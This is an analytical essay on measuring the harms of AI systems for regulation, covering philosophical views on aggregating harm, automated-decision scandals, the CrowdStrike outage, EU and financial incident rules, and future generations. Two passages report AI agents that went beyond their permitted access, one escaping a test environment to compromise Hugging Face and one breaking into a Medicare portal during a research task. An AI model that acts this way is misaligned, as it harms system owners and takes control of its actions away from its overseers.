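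Taurek first supposes that the drug belongs to David, the man who needs all of it. He thinks David may keep it, because none of the other five has a claim to it. If David may put his own life first, another owner may also choose to give him the drug, so there is no general duty to save the five. Taurek also could not make sense of the claim that five deaths are simply worse than one. The five deaths are worse for the five, but David's death is worse for David, and nobody suffers a loss five times as large as his. In the same way, many people's minor headaches do not give anyone the pain of a migraine.

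On Taurek's view, a regulator would have to consider what a system could do to a single person, and the number of people harmed or even killed would be irrelevant. If a second parole board wrongly held another 30 prisoners, the regulator would have no additional reason to act. However, Taurek was writing about someone with no special obligations to any of the people in danger, and a public regulator arguably has obligations to all of them.

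Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David's permission applies only to David. A man may perhaps save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but a bystander who would lose nothing either way should save the life. Saving the larger group, he wrote, treats people equally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Parfit also thought that suffering could be added across people. Fifty headaches involve more suffering than one, and about as much whether one person has all fifty or fifty people have one each. Together, the headaches can be as bad as a migraine without anyone having a migraine.

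This is a good answer where the harms are equal, and it supports comparing two parole tools or two similar chatbots by the number of people they affect. Where the harms are unequal, Parfit thought that enough minor pains spread over many people would be a worse outcome than one person's agony, but he allowed that we might still have to prevent the agony first, because the side with the larger total does not always have the most urgent claim. On that view, a regulator could accept that the recommender does more harm overall and still put the parole tool in a higher tier.

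### The man in the transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon defended the priority of grave harms in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, using a case that Bertram (2006) reproduces in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him very painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if they wait.

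Scanlon argued that we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, and people can object only on their own behalf. Each viewer can therefore object only to missing 15 minutes of football, which is a weaker objection than Jones's.

Bertram doubted that most people share this intuition, though the post's tone was not entirely serious. A commenter raised a better objection, that Jones is suffering a harm while the viewers are only missing a benefit. The difference matters for the recommender, which harms shoppers by making them pay more than they otherwise would. Someone could therefore side with Jones and still think that the overcharges count for something.

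Comparing people one at a time also gives strange results when the harms are nearly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case based on Parfit's work, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people each suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The single person has the strongest complaint, but sparing that person would mean that a million others suffer for almost as long. A regulator who reasoned this way about parole would worry more about a tool that wrongly held one prisoner for 366 days than about one that wrongly held a million prisoners for 365 days each.

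In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls his earlier thinking about aggregation "mistaken in several respects". He had let each person weigh an objection against only the single strongest reason on the other side, although his own theory requires taking everyone's reasons into account. He now considers a rescuer who can reach either one stranger on a rock or a larger group on another. The lone stranger's reason to want rescue and the equal reason of one group member counterbalance each other, but nothing counterbalances the reasons of the rest of the group. The lone stranger therefore cannot reasonably object if the rescuer goes to the group.

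The argument works only if people's reasons are equally strong. It would justify treating 60 wrongful detentions as worse than 30, but a shopper's reason to keep €2 is too weak to balance a prisoner's reason to want a year of freedom.

### From a death to a headache

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends adding up even the smallest harms. Most people would agree that enough mild ankle sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and that enough mild headaches are worse than one sprain. Norcross extends the chain upwards until some number of mutilations is worse than one death. If each step is right and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, some finite number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

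By the same reasoning, wrongly holding one person for a year is less bad than wrongly holding enough people for 11 months each. The steps can continue through a month, a night in a police cell and a missed day's pay to a €2 overcharge, so that enough overcharges are worse than one person's wrongful year in prison. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Norcross finds both hard to believe. In a chain that starts with a death, for example, rejecting the first step would mean that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe.

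Norcross also argues that people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience for other drivers. Yet most Americans do not think the government is obliged to impose one. One objection is that drivers choose the risk and benefit from the higher limit. Norcross answers that some of the people killed are children or pedestrians, and that others die from air pollution without going near a car. A critic could still conclude that the higher limit is wrong, but the same argument would then apply to a limit of 40 or 30 miles an hour, and eventually to private cars altogether, which very few people would want to ban.

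If Norcross is right, any harmful system could deserve the top tier if it reached enough people. A regulator could not use the head count alone, though, because the number needed depends on how much each person loses. On his view, enough €2 overcharges would outweigh 30 years of wrongful imprisonment, but whether 40 million is enough depends on whether each of those years is worth more or less than €2.7 million.

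### Adding up only comparable harms

Many people think that a large number of smaller harms can outweigh a few grave ones in some cases but not in others. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) proposed a principle that allows this. Each person who stands to lose something has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they stand to lose and the worse off they would be without help. A claim is "relevant" if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker ignores irrelevant claims, adds up the relevant ones weighted by their strength, and helps the side with the larger total.

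*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) argues that a smaller harm counts against a larger one only if a person could permissibly avoid the smaller harm themselves rather than save a stranger from the larger one. Someone may prevent their own paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, so preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving one life. But saving a life takes priority over preventing any number of headaches, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

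This fits what many people say they believe. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 64% thought that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving one young adult's life, but that preventing mild headaches could not, however many there were. Another 31% would always save the life, and only 4% thought that preventing enough of either harm could take priority. The respondents were mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, so the figures are a poor guide to public opinion.

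For the invented systems, the test prioritises preventing the parole tool's wrongful detentions. A shopper may not keep €2 if giving it up would spare a stranger a year in prison, so even 400 million overcharges do not count against the 30 detentions. The result would be different for a benefits system that wrongly made thousands of families homeless. A parent may keep the family's home rather than spare a stranger a year in prison, so those losses would count and could outweigh the detentions.

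The principle has trouble with longer lists, because whether a harm counts depends on which other harms are listed. Suppose a delivery app overcharges 100,000 customers by €10 each. It is presumably permissible to keep €2 rather than save a stranger €10, so a regulator comparing only the app and the recommender would add up the losses from each. The regulator would then put the recommender first, because its losses total €80 million and the app's total €1 million. If the parole tool were added to the list, neither set of losses would count. Critics find it implausible that the priority between two options should depend on which others are available. Voorhoeve tries to answer this objection.

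A law could avoid this by setting one fixed threshold for how severe a harm must be. Voorhoeve describes a Dutch health care advisory council's principles, under which only some burdens qualify for public resources and more severe ones get extra weight. An AI law could ignore the number of people affected unless each of them might lose, say, a month's income, a home or their freedom. The recommender would then stay out of the top tier however many users it had, although they would still overpay by €80 million a year.

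The positions lead to different tiers:

| Position | Does the number matter between equal harms? | Can many small harms outweigh a few grave ones? | Recommender or parole tool first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taurek | No | No | The number of people gives no reason for either |
| Parfit | Yes | They can be a worse outcome, but the grave harm may still come first | Left open |
| Scanlon | Yes | No, in the transmitter case | Parole tool |
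| Norcross | Yes | Yes, if there are enough of them | Depends on the value of a year |
| Voorhoeve | Yes | Only if the harms are comparable | Parole tool |

Four of the five would let the number of people affected decide between systems that threaten similar harms. A regulator is in an easier position than the rescuers in these examples, who can help only one side. It can put both systems in the top tier, and must choose between them only if it runs short of inspectors or money. Voorhoeve considers only harms with natural causes and decisions with certain outcomes. A parole board, however, imposes the harm itself, and nobody knows in advance which prisoners the tool will misjudge.

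### Three scandals

Real cases of automated decisions can show which counts would have given a warning. The three below are well known because they became scandals, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such systems fail. They are also likely to overrepresent grave harms, since losses of €2 a year rarely lead to lawsuits or public inquiries.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. It took a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. For example, someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they had no work. The system would treat the benefits as overpaid unless the person proved otherwise.

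In approving a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or roughly A$2,000 each. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. The figure of 433,000 therefore does not distinguish the hundreds of thousands of people who suffered moderate harm from the few who suffered irreparable harm.

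In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits. Small paperwork mistakes could cost a family a whole year's benefits, which often meant a debt of tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found that the software that selected applications for closer checks had discriminated by using applicants' nationality as a risk factor. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised about 40,000. Statistics Netherlands initially counted 1,115 children from affected families whom the authorities placed in care between 2015 and 2020, though that figure does not show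 that the debts were the cause.

Far fewer people are known to have been wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurry image from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photo. According to his lawsuit, the police held him for about 30 hours. Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when she was arrested, have also sued Detroit over arrests that followed false matches.

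The city settled with Williams in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone. At the same rate per hour of detention, a wrongful year would be worth about $88 million, more than 1,700 times the federal maximum. The settlement also reflects the humiliation of the arrest and the risk of losing in court, so it isn't a price for time alone. Still, with a gap this large, existing payments are little help in choosing one value for a wrongful year in prison.

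Before these systems went wrong, the four cut-offs from the start would have treated them very differently:

| System | More than 1 million users | 1 million or more people exposed | 1,000 people harmed a year | One death a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No: one agency | Yes, at the pace of late 2016, when it sent about 20,000 notices a week | Not on the government's assumptions | Not foreseen |
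| Dutch benefits checks | No: one tax authority | Yes, if the count includes both parents and children | Not on the government's assumptions | Not foreseen |
| Detroit's face searches | No: a few police staff | Yes: the state's database had about 49 million photos | No | Not foreseen |

Counting users would have missed all three. Counting the people exposed would have caught them, but it would also have caught almost every national tax, licensing or benefits database, most of which never cause a scandal. The number of people harmed looks like the most relevant count, and with hindsight it would have put Robodebt and the Dutch checks in the top tier. But beforehand, both governments thought they were recovering money that people owed, so an official estimating how many innocent people would be harmed would probably have forecast close to zero.

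The EU's list of high-risk uses would cover two of the three systems today, because it includes remote biometric identification and AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits. Robodebt's averaging was such simple arithmetic that it might not count as AI. None of the three systems would come close to meeting the American casualty thresholds.

Officials in all three places could have worked out in advance what a mistake would do to one person: a debt for money they did not owe, the loss of a year's childcare benefits, or an arrest. That would have been easier than forecasting the number of victims. Judging systems by the gravity of a single mistake would also flag many that work well, and we cannot tell how many from three scandals. But once officials knew how badly a mistake could harm someone, they could have used the number of people exposed to decide where to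 check for errors first. Australia had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, and Robodebt was sending out that many notices in a week.

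## Harm to institutions, infrastructure and companies

Robodebt, the Dutch benefits checks and Detroit's false arrests all harmed individuals, so an investigator could in principle list the victims by name. Other AI failures damage a company, a power grid or a court. A head count can miss that damage when the direct victim is an organisation, when everyone is harmed very slightly, or when the harm starts with a few victims and spreads to many.

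An organisation is the direct victim when an AI system breaks into its computers. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its agents had escaped from a test environment, gained access to the internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A regulator could count the company as one victim, or count its staff, or count every developer who relies on its website, so the number for the same incident could be anywhere from one to several million.

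Harm to a public institution can be spread so thinly that nobody notices their own share. A forged recording of a judge taking a bribe might make a whole country trust its courts a little less. Few people could show what they had lost, but the harm would be real if fraud victims stopped bringing cases. The head count would be the whole population, whether the cause was a rumour that people forget in a week or an attack that leaves an election result impossible to verify. HUDERIA avoids this problem by testing effects on democracy and the rule of law separately.

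System C, the grid controller, has one user. If it fails, it harms the grid operator first and then the 3 million people who lose power. That figure leaves out people who still have electricity but depend on a waterworks, a hospital or a mobile network inside the blackout area.

### One supplier's faulty update

On 19 July 2024, a mistake at a single supplier disrupted many organisations, although it did not involve AI. CrowdStrike, which sells software that detects attacks on computers, sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. Someone had to repair each computer in person, which took many organisations hours or even days (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*).

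The size of the CrowdStrike outage depends on what is counted. CrowdStrike had nearly 30,000 subscribers, according to Nadeau's *Recent CrowdStrike outage*. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the CrowdStrike update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. It said the effects were so broad because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services.

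The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage disrupted one in four Fortune 500 companies, including every airline among them, and cost the affected companies $5.4 billion (Axios, *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights, according to Fortune (2024). If each flight would have carried 150 passengers, the cancellations at this one CrowdStrike customer disrupted the travel plans of about a million people.

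CrowdStrike would have met a threshold of a million users only if the regulator counted computers rather than subscribers. The EU's figure of 10,000 business users for general-purpose AI models suits suppliers of this kind better. CrowdStrike would have met it if a third of its subscribers were EU businesses.

Patients are the hardest to count. Tully and colleagues were already scanning the internet addresses of American hospitals to detect ransomware attacks, and they found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with available data. They classed 239 of the 1,098 services that stopped responding as directly relevant to patients, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. But a scan from outside a hospital cannot detect whether staff found another way to do the work or whether anyone received worse care.

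Even better records might not show how many people were harmed. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* examined a 2017 ransomware attack on Britain's health service. Attendances and admissions fell significantly at infected hospitals, and five had to divert emergency patients. The study found no reported increase in deaths, but it calls mortality a crude measure of harm to patients. Mortality figures would not count a patient who survived but was diagnosed a month late, for example.

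### A breach with no known victims

The break-in at a Medicare portal in June 2026 had no known human victims. The portal publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked an agent to study medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then broke into the Medicare portal. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

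OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, almost two months later, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, including on companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the breach. One recommendation was to consider options for criminal law reform. The review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models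 from causing harm.

Part of this reaction may have been political, since governments dislike learning that a foreign company's software has broken into their systems. But there was also good reason for concern, because the agent broke into a server to complete an ordinary research task and its developer took weeks to find out. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes a security researcher who warns that other organisations probably cannot see what their agents are doing either.

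The breach should therefore raise an official's estimate of how often agents will break into systems, including ones that hold medical records. A count of the people harmed in June leaves out this evidence because nobody was harmed.

### What the EU AI Act treats as a serious incident

Under the EU AI Act, whether a provider must report a failure depends on the kind and severity of harm, not the number of people affected. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems have two days to report an infrastructure disruption and ten to report a death, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose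 models sets the same deadlines.

The word "irreversible" narrows the infrastructure category a great deal. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples such as records that nobody can reliably reconstruct, or a power substation that would take years to replace. If the grid controller cut off 3 million people for a day and the operator then restored the supply, the disruption would be serious but probably not irreversible. A fault that destroyed a substation might qualify even if the operator rerouted the power and hardly any customers noticed.

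The blackout would still count if it seriously harmed even one person's health, directly or indirectly. A real blackout of that size would probably hurt someone. The provider might therefore have to report it because of a single hospital patient, while the 3 million people without power would not affect the legal test.

The CrowdStrike outage would also have been a borderline case if high-risk AI had caused it. Technicians could repair the computers, and lost revenue is not the same as harm to property. Under the Commission's draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose. Assessors should also consider effects on related operations, which might include some of the grounded flights. But a provider could plausibly argue that an outage costing billions of dollars was not a serious incident unless it harmed someone's health or destroyed essential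 records.

Article 3(49) sets no minimum number of victims for breaches of fundamental rights, but the European Commission's draft would require reports only of breaches that interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale". The provider of the parole tool could argue that 30 wrongful detentions a year are too few to meet that condition.

The draft also names the functioning of democratic institutions as a collective interest, so harm to it can be part of a "widespread infringement", which providers must report within two days. However, the incident must still fit one of the four categories above. A gradual loss of trust in elections would rarely fit one unless the system had broken a law that protects rights.

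The duty to report does not apply yet. It starts on the same postponed dates as the other duties for high-risk systems, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Even in Europe, the Medicare breach would not have been reportable under these rules, because they cover only high-risk systems. General-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate reporting duty, but the breach does not clearly fit any of the four categories.

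### Clients, counterparts and transactions under DORA

Financial regulators have more experience of measuring damage that spreads from one organisation to another. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major incidents involving their computer systems to their supervisors. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* sets the criteria for a major incident.

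The regulation counts clients, financial counterparts and transactions separately. Clients can be people or companies. Financial counterparts are the parties with which the firm has contracts in the financial markets, such as the banks that trade through a clearing house.

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | Any one of: over 10% of the clients who use the service; over 100,000 clients; over 30% of the counterparts involved in the service; over 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions |
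| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints from different clients |
| Duration | Over 24 hours, or over 2 hours of downtime in services that support critical functions |
| Geographical spread | Effects in at least two member states |
| Data losses | Harm to the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements, or a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses |
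| Economic impact | Costs and losses to the firm of over €100,000 |

The percentage thresholds cover incidents that are small in absolute terms but large for the organisation. If a bank with 50,000 clients locks out 6,000 of them, the incident passes the threshold because it affects 12% of clients. An incident at a clearing house with 40 counterparts passes if it affects 13 of them, although 13 victims would be negligible under most other rules. The absolute threshold covers incidents that affect many people but only a small share of an organisation's clients. If a bank with 20 million clients locks out 150,000 of them, the incident affects less than 1% of clients but passes because the number exceeds 100,000.

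Even one affected client or counterpart can be enough if the effect would matter to the firm's business objectives or to market efficiency. This usefully corrects a head count, because losing one very large trading partner may do more damage than a thousand locked accounts.

An incident is major only if it affects a critical service and passes at least two of the thresholds in the table. The exception is a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses, which does not have to pass a second threshold. A bank would therefore have to report some break-ins that affected no clients. It is unclear whether the exception would cover an accident like the Medicare breach, in which an agent looking for spending statistics broke in without any obvious malice.

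DORA also requires most firms to assess small incidents together if they have the same apparent cause and happen at least twice within six months. A similar rule in the American frontier laws would let regulators count attacks together when each falls below the casualty threshold, if the same fault in a model made them all possible.

### Critical services and systemically important banks

DORA's thresholds apply only after an incident, but the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, known as CER, helps governments decide in advance which operators of essential services need extra protection. According to the European Union's *Article 7 Significant disruptive effect* (2022), governments must consider:

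- the number of users who rely on the service
- how far other sectors depend on it
- how severely and for how long an incident could affect the economy, society, the environment, public safety or health
- the operator's market share

The CER directive adds the area that an incident could affect and the availability of alternatives. The most important difference for the grid controller is that the directive counts the 3 million users of the electricity supply rather than the single user of the software behind it. Vietnam's scale criterion has much the same effect.

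Even a small operator can be critical. A firm with a dozen staff, for example, could run the only water treatment plant on an island. NIS2, the European Union's main cybersecurity directive, applies to critical entities of any size (European Union, 2022).

NIS2's detailed rules for cloud services and certain other digital businesses also count harm to the company itself. Under the European Union's *Article 3 Significant incidents* (2024), an incident is significant if it could directly cost the firm more than €500,000 or 5% of its yearly turnover, whichever is lower. For a company with a turnover of €2 million, the threshold is €100,000. The theft of trade secrets also qualifies, so a firm may have to report an incident that none of its customers notice.

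Bank regulators go furthest in measuring connections. The Bank for International Settlements' standard *Global systemically important banks* concerns banks that governments might feel unable to let fail because of their size, interconnectedness, complexity, lack of substitutability or global scope. Interconnectedness is measured by how much a bank owes other financial institutions and how much they owe it. A bank is hard to replace if it handles a large share of payments or holds a large share of other investors' assets.

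As BIS explains, a sample of banks must report these figures to their national supervisors. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, uses them to calculate a score for each bank. Banks that score above a cut-off enter the top group and must hold more capital to absorb losses. Supervisors can also use their own judgement.

The score does not include the number of customers. State Street and BNY mainly serve other financial institutions, yet both have been on the list, because many investors would struggle if these banks suddenly stopped operating.

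DORA applies similar reasoning to suppliers. Under the European Union's *Article 2 Systemic impact of ICT third-party service providers* (2024), the authorities calculate what share of each type of financial firm relies on the same technology provider for critical functions, and what share of assets those firms hold. A supplier with only 200 customers could be critical if those customers included most of Europe's large banks.

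### Which measures could carry over to AI

Regulators could use some of these measures for AI almost unchanged. Others would require information about who depends on which model, and there is no general system for collecting it.

| Measure | What a regulator would count for AI | Availability of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | People and companies that lost a service or received wrong results | Providers know their direct customers, and those customers know their own |
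| Transactions | Decisions or requests during the failure | Usually in company logs |
| Downtime and cost | Hours of disruption and losses to each company | Companies can estimate both |
| Dependence of other sectors | Essential services that would stop if the model failed | Nobody collects this across sectors |
| Interconnectedness | Products built on the model, including those that other suppliers resell | Nobody has the whole chain |
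| Substitutability | Time that customers would need to switch to another model | Nobody measures this routinely |

Finance is a partial exception because DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. European authorities could use these registers to count the banks that buy services from a particular AI provider. Extending such registers to hospitals, courts and power companies would be expensive but not technically difficult. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be harder to track because their developers may not know who uses them.

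Competing software products can also be worse substitutes than they appear. A hospital might buy one diagnostic tool and keep a competitor's as a backup, without knowing that both are built on the same model. A fault in that model could disable both tools and leave the hospital with no backup. A regulator who looked only at the suppliers' market shares would see healthy competition and miss the shared dependence.

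Outside measurement can fill some of the gaps. Tully and colleagues detected the hospital disruptions without asking any hospital to report them, and similar scans might reveal that services built on one model had all failed in the same hour. However, this works only for complete failures, because a model that gave slightly wrong answers would still respond to every scan.

### Whether a count of indirect victims would be enough

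Supporters of counting people reply that a company cannot feel pain and a power grid has no interests of its own. In their view, harm to them matters because it eventually harms shareholders, workers, patients or voters, so a careful count of indirect victims should include everything worth measuring.

The reply is plausible as a claim about what matters, and most of the regulators above could accept it. Governments protect power grids for the sake of the people who use electricity. But the reply is much weaker as advice on how to measure risk.

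Fortune reported that Delta expected to lose $380 million in revenue, mainly because of refunds and compensation to customers. Counting a refunded ticket as a loss to both the passenger and the airline would count the same money twice. The airline's remaining loss falls on its shareholders, who include millions of people saving for a pension. In a count of people affected, each shareholder would be one victim, and so would a passenger who missed a parent's funeral.

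Counting the people affected doesn't help officials compare harms to public institutions. Any harm to a national court system affects everyone in the country, and so does any harm to the next election, so the count is the same for both. To tell them apart, an official would need to know how much damage each did and how long it would last.

The Medicare breach has the reverse problem, because tracing its effects further still turns up no victims. A defender of counting could fairly answer that the breach was a warning, not a harm to an institution, and that it belongs in the estimate of how likely future harm is. If so, a reporting rule that applies only when there are victims would miss the warning.

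### How far down the chain to count

The reply is most convincing for harm that spreads, as in a blackout, because real people suffer at each step. But it is hard to decide where to stop counting. Suppose that a failure of the grid controller costs each of the 3 million people without power €100. The next people affected might be customers of a factory that cannot deliver on time, followed by those customers' own customers. Suppose also that each step reaches four times as many new people as the step before, but costs each of them only a tenth as much.

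| Step | New people | Loss per person | Loss at this step | People so far | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | €100 | €300 million | 3 million | €300 million |
| 2 | 12 million | €10 | €120 million | 15 million | €420 million |
| 3 | 48 million | €1 | €48 million | 63 million | €468 million |
| 4 | 192 million | €0.10 | €19 million | 255 million | €487 million |

Each step affects four times as many people as the previous one, and each person loses a tenth as much, so each step adds 40% of the loss that the previous one added. The total loss can therefore never exceed €500 million, however long the chain, and the first step accounts for 60% of that. But the number of people affected keeps growing until there is no one left for the chain to reach. By the fourth step it is 85 times as large as at the start, and three-quarters of those people have lost ten cents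 each.

An assessor who measures losses can therefore stop after two or three steps without missing much, as long as each step adds less than the one before. If the loss per person fell only to a third of its previous level at each step, every step would add a third more than the last, and the fourth would add about €711 million, more than twice the first. Financial crises can spread like this for a while, when one bank's failure weakens several others. Early losses are then a poor guide to the final total, which is why bank regulators measure the connections between banks before any of them fail.

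Existing rules differ on whom to count. Under DORA, a bank counts only its clients and any third parties named as beneficiaries in their contracts. If an incident delays the wages of a company's 8,000 staff, the bank will normally count only the company, as one client. This rule is easy to apply, but it would leave Delta's passengers out of a count of people affected by the CrowdStrike outage.

Under the Commission's draft guidance for the AI Act, by contrast, harm counts if it would not have happened without the incident, even if someone else's decision came in between, as when a doctor relies on an AI system's faulty analysis of a scan. The ten-cent losses in the table would also pass that test, but the requirement that the harm be serious excludes them.

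A regulator could make that requirement explicit by counting only people who lose more than a set amount. The blackout has 3 million victims if the minimum is €50, 15 million if it is €5, and at least 255 million if it is five cents. An official who wants to count indirect victims must therefore decide how much harm makes someone a victim.

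## People who do not yet exist

An AI failure can also harm people born long after it happens. Suppose an AI program helps engineers choose a site for a chemical waste store, and an error in the program causes the store to leak, poisoning 20 people a year for 10,000 years. That is 200,000 people in total, fewer than 1% of whom are alive today. An assessor who counts the victims in an average year gets 20, fewer than the 30 prisoners wrongly held because of the parole tool. This count leaves out how long each harm lasts. The parole board can drop its tool next year, but the leak will continue for thousands of years.

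Head counts usually leave out these later victims for practical reasons. Unborn people have no chatbot accounts, so a count of users cannot include them, and they cannot complain, sue or vote. Forecasts of harm also tend to cover a short period, such as a year, or the five years that Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to consider.

An injury is no less important because its victim does not yet exist. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. He thinks it makes no moral difference that the child did not exist when he left the glass there. An assessor who agrees could count future victims by forecasting further ahead, but many decisions also change who will be born.

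### A catastrophe that is worse for nobody

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit compares two causes of a nuclear catastrophe. In one, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of buried waste, and two centuries later leaking radiation kills and injures thousands of people. In the other, a community chooses a risky energy policy over a safe one. The risky policy gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for two centuries, then causes a similar catastrophe.

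The technician's victims would have been born whether or not he checked the tank, so he made them worse off. But the energy policy affects who is born. It changes the details of people's lives, so some marry different partners, and even the same couples conceive at different times. A child conceived more than a month earlier or later would be a different child. These differences spread, and Parfit thinks it plausible that after two centuries nobody alive would have existed under the safe policy. He asks how many of us could truly say we would have been born even if railways had never been invented.

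The people affected by the risky policy's catastrophe would therefore never have existed without the policy. If their lives are worth living despite the catastrophe, the policy is not worse for them. Parfit calls this the non-identity problem. If only people whom a decision makes worse off count as its victims, the count includes the thousands harmed by the technician but nobody affected by the policy.

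The same reasoning applies to the waste store. A different site would have changed where people lived and whom they met, and therefore who was born. After a few centuries, hardly any of the people the store poisoned would have been better off if the engineers had built it elsewhere.

### Whether such people are victims

On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. This implies that choices like the risky policy are not wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a few philosophers who accept that conclusion. One of them, David Boonin, suggests that we object to such choices out of habit, because people who are badly off have usually been made worse off by something. Many courts reason similarly. When a child with a serious genetic disorder sues because doctors failed to warn the parents of the risk, most courts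 reject the claim, since with a proper warning that child would probably never have been born.

On the impersonal view, one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for any particular person. An assessor compares how well people live in each outcome, whoever they are. Parfit tests this view with two medical programmes, when there is money for only one. The first would treat pregnant women for a condition that disables the child they are carrying. The second would advise women with a different condition to wait two months before conceiving. The condition would have cleared by then, and they would have a different child, without the disability. Each programme would prevent 1,000 cases of disability a year.

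On a person-affecting count, cancelling the first programme creates 1,000 victims a year, and cancelling the second creates none. Parfit is inclined to think the programmes equally worthwhile. A health official who just counted cases of the disability would agree, because the total is the same whichever programme is cancelled. Counting cases is also more practical for AI regulators, who can try to forecast how many people a leak will poison but cannot work out which of those people would have existed without it.

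The impersonal view faces a problem when a decision changes how many people exist. On its simplest version, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers give weight to both views, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they have not yet explained how to balance the two in enough detail for the result to be tested. Philosophers therefore have no agreed weight for future people that a regulator could use.

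### The argument from the size of the future

The stakes are highest for extinction, because it would prevent all later generations from existing. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quotes Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion, and the second would kill only 80 million more. Yet Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second would end human history.

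Longtermists, who think that effects on the far future should be a leading concern today, build on this idea. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), argue that in the most important decisions people now face, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their argument estimates how many people are at stake. It assumes a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with at least ten billion lives per century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so survival would mean 10^17 lives. Multiplying by 0.1% gives 10^14, or 100 trillion expected future people, about 12,000 for each person alive today.

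Bostrom starts from a smaller population, a billion people alive at any time, but does not reduce the total for the chance that humanity dies out early, and arrives at 10^16 lives. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives. He assumes that the value of a life does not depend on when it is lived or on whether the person already exists. Someone with a person-affecting view would dispute this assumption.

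### Replies to the longtermists

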